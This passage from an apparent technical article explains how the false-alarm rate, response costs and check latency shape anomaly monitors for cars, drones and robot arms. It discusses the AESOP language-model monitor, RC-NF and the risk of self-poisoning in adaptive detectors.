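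share of alarms that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At two frames a second, the detector checks 120 frames a minute and raises about 6 false alarms. A real target appears about once in 83 minutes, after some 500 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

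This detector could have an AUROC of 0.98, and 95% of its alarms would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of targets and ordinary frames. The difference comes entirely from π, the proportion of frames that are targets.

One way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after several alarms in a row, as Runwal and colleagues recommend for their vehicle monitor. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 67 minutes, compared with six single false alarms a minute. However, successive frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs and the reduction is smaller. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by a second, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres.

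### When a response is worth its cost

A correct alarm in 530 may still justify a cheap response. Let p be the probability of harm if the system does not respond, and L the loss if that harm occurs. A response has its own cost, F, whether or not there was any danger, and it reduces the loss from L to R. The expected costs are

without a response: pL

with a response: F + pR

Responding is cheaper when pL > F + pR, which for R < L gives

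p > F / (L − R)

With L = 1,000 and R = 100, a car on an empty street, where stopping costs 5, should stop when p exceeds 5/900, or about 0.6%. On a motorway, where a stopped car may cause a collision, stopping might cost 200, and the threshold rises to 200/900, or about 22%. If stopping cost more than 900, it would never be worth it. When R = 0, the rule is essentially the one for classifiers that may decline to answer, a problem that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970.

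The same costs can be used to choose between the low and high thresholds in the first table. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are errors, every error causes harm unless the monitor rejects it, and every rejection triggers the response. The table below gives the total cost for each threshold.

| Threshold | Response costs 5 | Response costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35,000 | 925,000 |
| High | 53,000 | 368,000 |
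| No monitor | 100,000 | 100,000 |

When the response costs little, the low threshold is best, even though nearly half of the correct answers trigger an alarm. When the response costs 200, both thresholds are much worse than no monitor. The g-mean can't show this because it doesn't account for costs or how common errors are.

A system usually has more than two options. Suppose that slowing down adds a fixed loss of 0.5 but reduces the loss of 1,000 to 600. On the empty street, continuing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.125%, slowing down when p is between 0.125% and 0.9%, and stopping when p is higher. In the rare-target example, p is about 0.19% after a single alarm from the detector, so the car should slow down.

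One novelty score therefore can't serve every situation. A boat in the next lane and a boat in the car's path can get the same score but have very different probabilities of causing harm. Even if engineers knew p exactly, the threshold would depend on the road and the available responses. The rule also needs values for L, R and F, and putting a number on an injury is a judgement that no detector can supply.

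### A fast check, a slow check and a planner

A minor response can give a system time to determine whether a drastic one is necessary. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a three-part monitor built on this principle, mainly for drones.

The fast check turns a description of the current scene into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. It compares this embedding e with the stored embeddings e_i of scenes from normal operation. The simplest score is

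s(e) = −max_i cos(e, e_i)

which is high when even the most similar earlier scene is not very similar. The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of the scores of the stored scenes. Each stored scene has to be left out of its own comparison, or it would match itself perfectly.

An alarm starts the slow check, in which a language model receives the description and writes out its reasoning about whether the anomaly matters. The model then chooses to continue or to use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

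While the slow check runs, the planner computes one path to the goal and one to each available fallback. It makes the fallback paths identical for as long as the check may take, so the drone can still act on the result, whatever it is.

The invented car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose an odd object lies 60 metres ahead and the slow check takes 1.5 seconds. If the car keeps its speed, it has only 30 metres left when the check finishes and can't stop in time. If it brakes gently during the check, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it has about 31.7 metres left and needs 31.5, so it can still stop. If the object proves harmless, the car has lost little speed.

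Sinha and colleagues tested the planner in 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly. They assumed the slow check took up to 1.5 seconds.

| Planner | Reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks open but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% follows from the design. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen fallback if the answer arrives in time and the drone moves as its model predicts. The figure doesn't measure whether the language model chose the right fallback. Sinha and colleagues tested the language model's judgement separately, on text descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

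The assumed delay is the weak point. On the drone's own computer, the measured times were as follows.

| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.023 s |
| Object detector (OWL-ViT) | 0.025 s |
| Embedding with a small model (MPNet) | 0.028 s |
| Embedding with a larger model (Mistral) | 0.32 s |
| Slow check with GPT-3.5, over the network | 3.1 s |
| Slow check with GPT-4, over the network | 18.9 s |

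GPT-4 took more than twelve times as long as the simulation allowed. At 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one of the simulated flights, the drone would cover 47 metres before GPT-4 answered. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the flights with a real drone. The drone diverted to a second landing site when another drone occupied the first, went to a holding zone when both were occupied, and landed normally when the fast check flagged a harmless keyboard on the ground. These flights demonstrate three situations but don't establish a success rate. Newer models and faster connections change the times, but the planner still needs an upper limit on the delay.

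The choice of embedding model for the fast check trades speed against detection. In the driving simulations with billboards and trucks, given correct scene descriptions, Mistral's embeddings caught 95% of the anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate, the same figures as in the rare-target example. MPNet is over ten times faster but caught 69%.

Using both checks can work better than using either alone. If the slow check cleared 90% of false alarms and confirmed 89% of real ones, about 1 in 60 confirmed alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 530 alarms without the slow check. The probability of harm would rise to 1.7%, enough to justify stopping on the empty street but not on the motorway. This estimate combines rates from different tests, and the slow check may do better or worse on the ordinary scenes that cause most false alarms.

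Frequent false alarms also keep the slow check busy. With six evenly spaced false alarms a minute, GPT-3.5 would be running almost a third of the time, and the vehicle would drive cautiously during each check. GPT-4 would take longer than the ten seconds between alarms, so its backlog would keep growing.

The threshold can also fail on new roads. With CLIP image embeddings, the false alarm rate was 5% when the stored scenes included the same routes and 57% when they did not. With Mistral text embeddings, it rose only to 19%. Sinha and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual features in CLIP's embeddings, which make an unfamiliar street look anomalous even if it contains nothing anomalous.

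### Faster monitors for cars and robot arms

Two papers from March 2026 describe faster ways to raise an alarm. In one, Runwal and colleagues present a vehicle monitor designed to hand control to a separate fail-safe system when it finds an anomaly. With a faster method of computing attention, the monitor's vision-language model took about 0.49 seconds per video segment on a high-end desktop graphics card. Without such optimisation, it took around 25 seconds per frame.

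The car's reaction time would be longer than half a second. In the video test, each segment lasted five seconds and a new one began every two seconds. If a hazard appears just after one segment ends, up to two seconds pass before the next one ends. With the half second added, the alarm could come 2.5 seconds after the hazard appears, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would have travelled 50 metres by then. Runwal and colleagues argue that such hazards develop over seconds, which is more plausible for a truck carrying traffic lights than for a sofa falling off a trailer.

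They also set goals using the ISO 26262 scale of automotive safety levels, which runs from A to D, the strictest. They place a missed hazard at level D and a needless handover at level B. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept a low detection rate because needless handovers are more disruptive than misses that the main software can deal with. The same threshold can't be based on both views. The false alarm rate allowed by their goal of 80% correct alarms also depends on how rare hazards are. If 1 frame in 10,000 is hazardous and the detector catches 90% of those frames, the goal would allow about one false alarm in 44,000 frames.

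*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a robot arm with a flow model instead of a language model. The flow, trained only on successful demonstrations, estimates how likely the objects' movement is, given the arm's position and the task, and the monitor raises an alarm if the likelihood is too low. Processing a frame took 86.7 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, including 50 to outline the objects and 30 to run the flow. On simulated faults, such as a gripper that fails to close, the monitor's average AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.850 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did no better than chance when the arm moved towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser.

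This monitor is faster partly because it checks only whether a movement fits the task, not whether a deviation matters. For an arm that handles a ball and a drawer, a needless response wastes only a few seconds, so the threshold can be low under the cost rule. The arm first moves back towards its starting position and tries again once the score is normal. If that isn't enough, for instance because someone has closed the drawer, a person or a language model makes a new plan. The arm can usually wait for the new plan without risk, whereas a drone in the air or a car on a motorway has no equally safe way to pause. Zhou and colleagues show these recoveries on a real arm but report no success rates for them.

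### Matching the response to the finding

An alarm can mean that an input looks new, that it belongs to a new class, that the model is probably wrong, or that harm is likely. These cases call for different responses.

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance, correct output | Snow covers the car ahead. | Continue, and log the image. |
| New class, no danger | A boat passes in the next lane. | Continue, log the image and consider a new label. |
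| Doubtful output, plenty of time | A classifier is unsure about a cell in a cervical smear. | Ask a specialist. |
| Possible danger, a little time | A dark shape lies far ahead in the lane. | Slow down and check again. |
| Probable danger, stopping is cheap | A sofa lies in the lane of an empty street. | Stop. |
| Probable danger, stopping is risky | A sofa lies in the lane of a busy motorway. | Slow down or change lanes, and stop only at a higher probability of harm. |

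A novelty score is best suited to logging, which doesn't require an estimate of harm. A false alarm takes up some storage and perhaps a few seconds of someone's attention later, so the threshold can be low.

Asking a person makes sense only if they can answer in time and there are few enough alarms to review. Six alarms a minute would soon exhaust a reviewer's attention. The answers can also help set the threshold. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to estimate the current false positive rate and keeps adjusting the threshold so that the rate stays below a chosen limit. It also updates the scoring function once it has identified enough new OOD inputs.

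Sinha and colleagues suggest using the slow check for some of this teaching, so that the fast check stops flagging anomalies that the language model has already classified as harmless. This would save time, but if the language model once classified a dangerous scene as harmless, the fast check would let similar scenes through from then on without the slow check. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* analyses a related risk in detectors that learn from their own decisions. Wrong entries in a detector's memory can lead it to admit more of them, and for some scoring functions the problem grows abruptly once contamination passes a critical level. Reducing contamination to just below that level doesn't undo the damage, so a person should check logged inputs before a detector learns from them.
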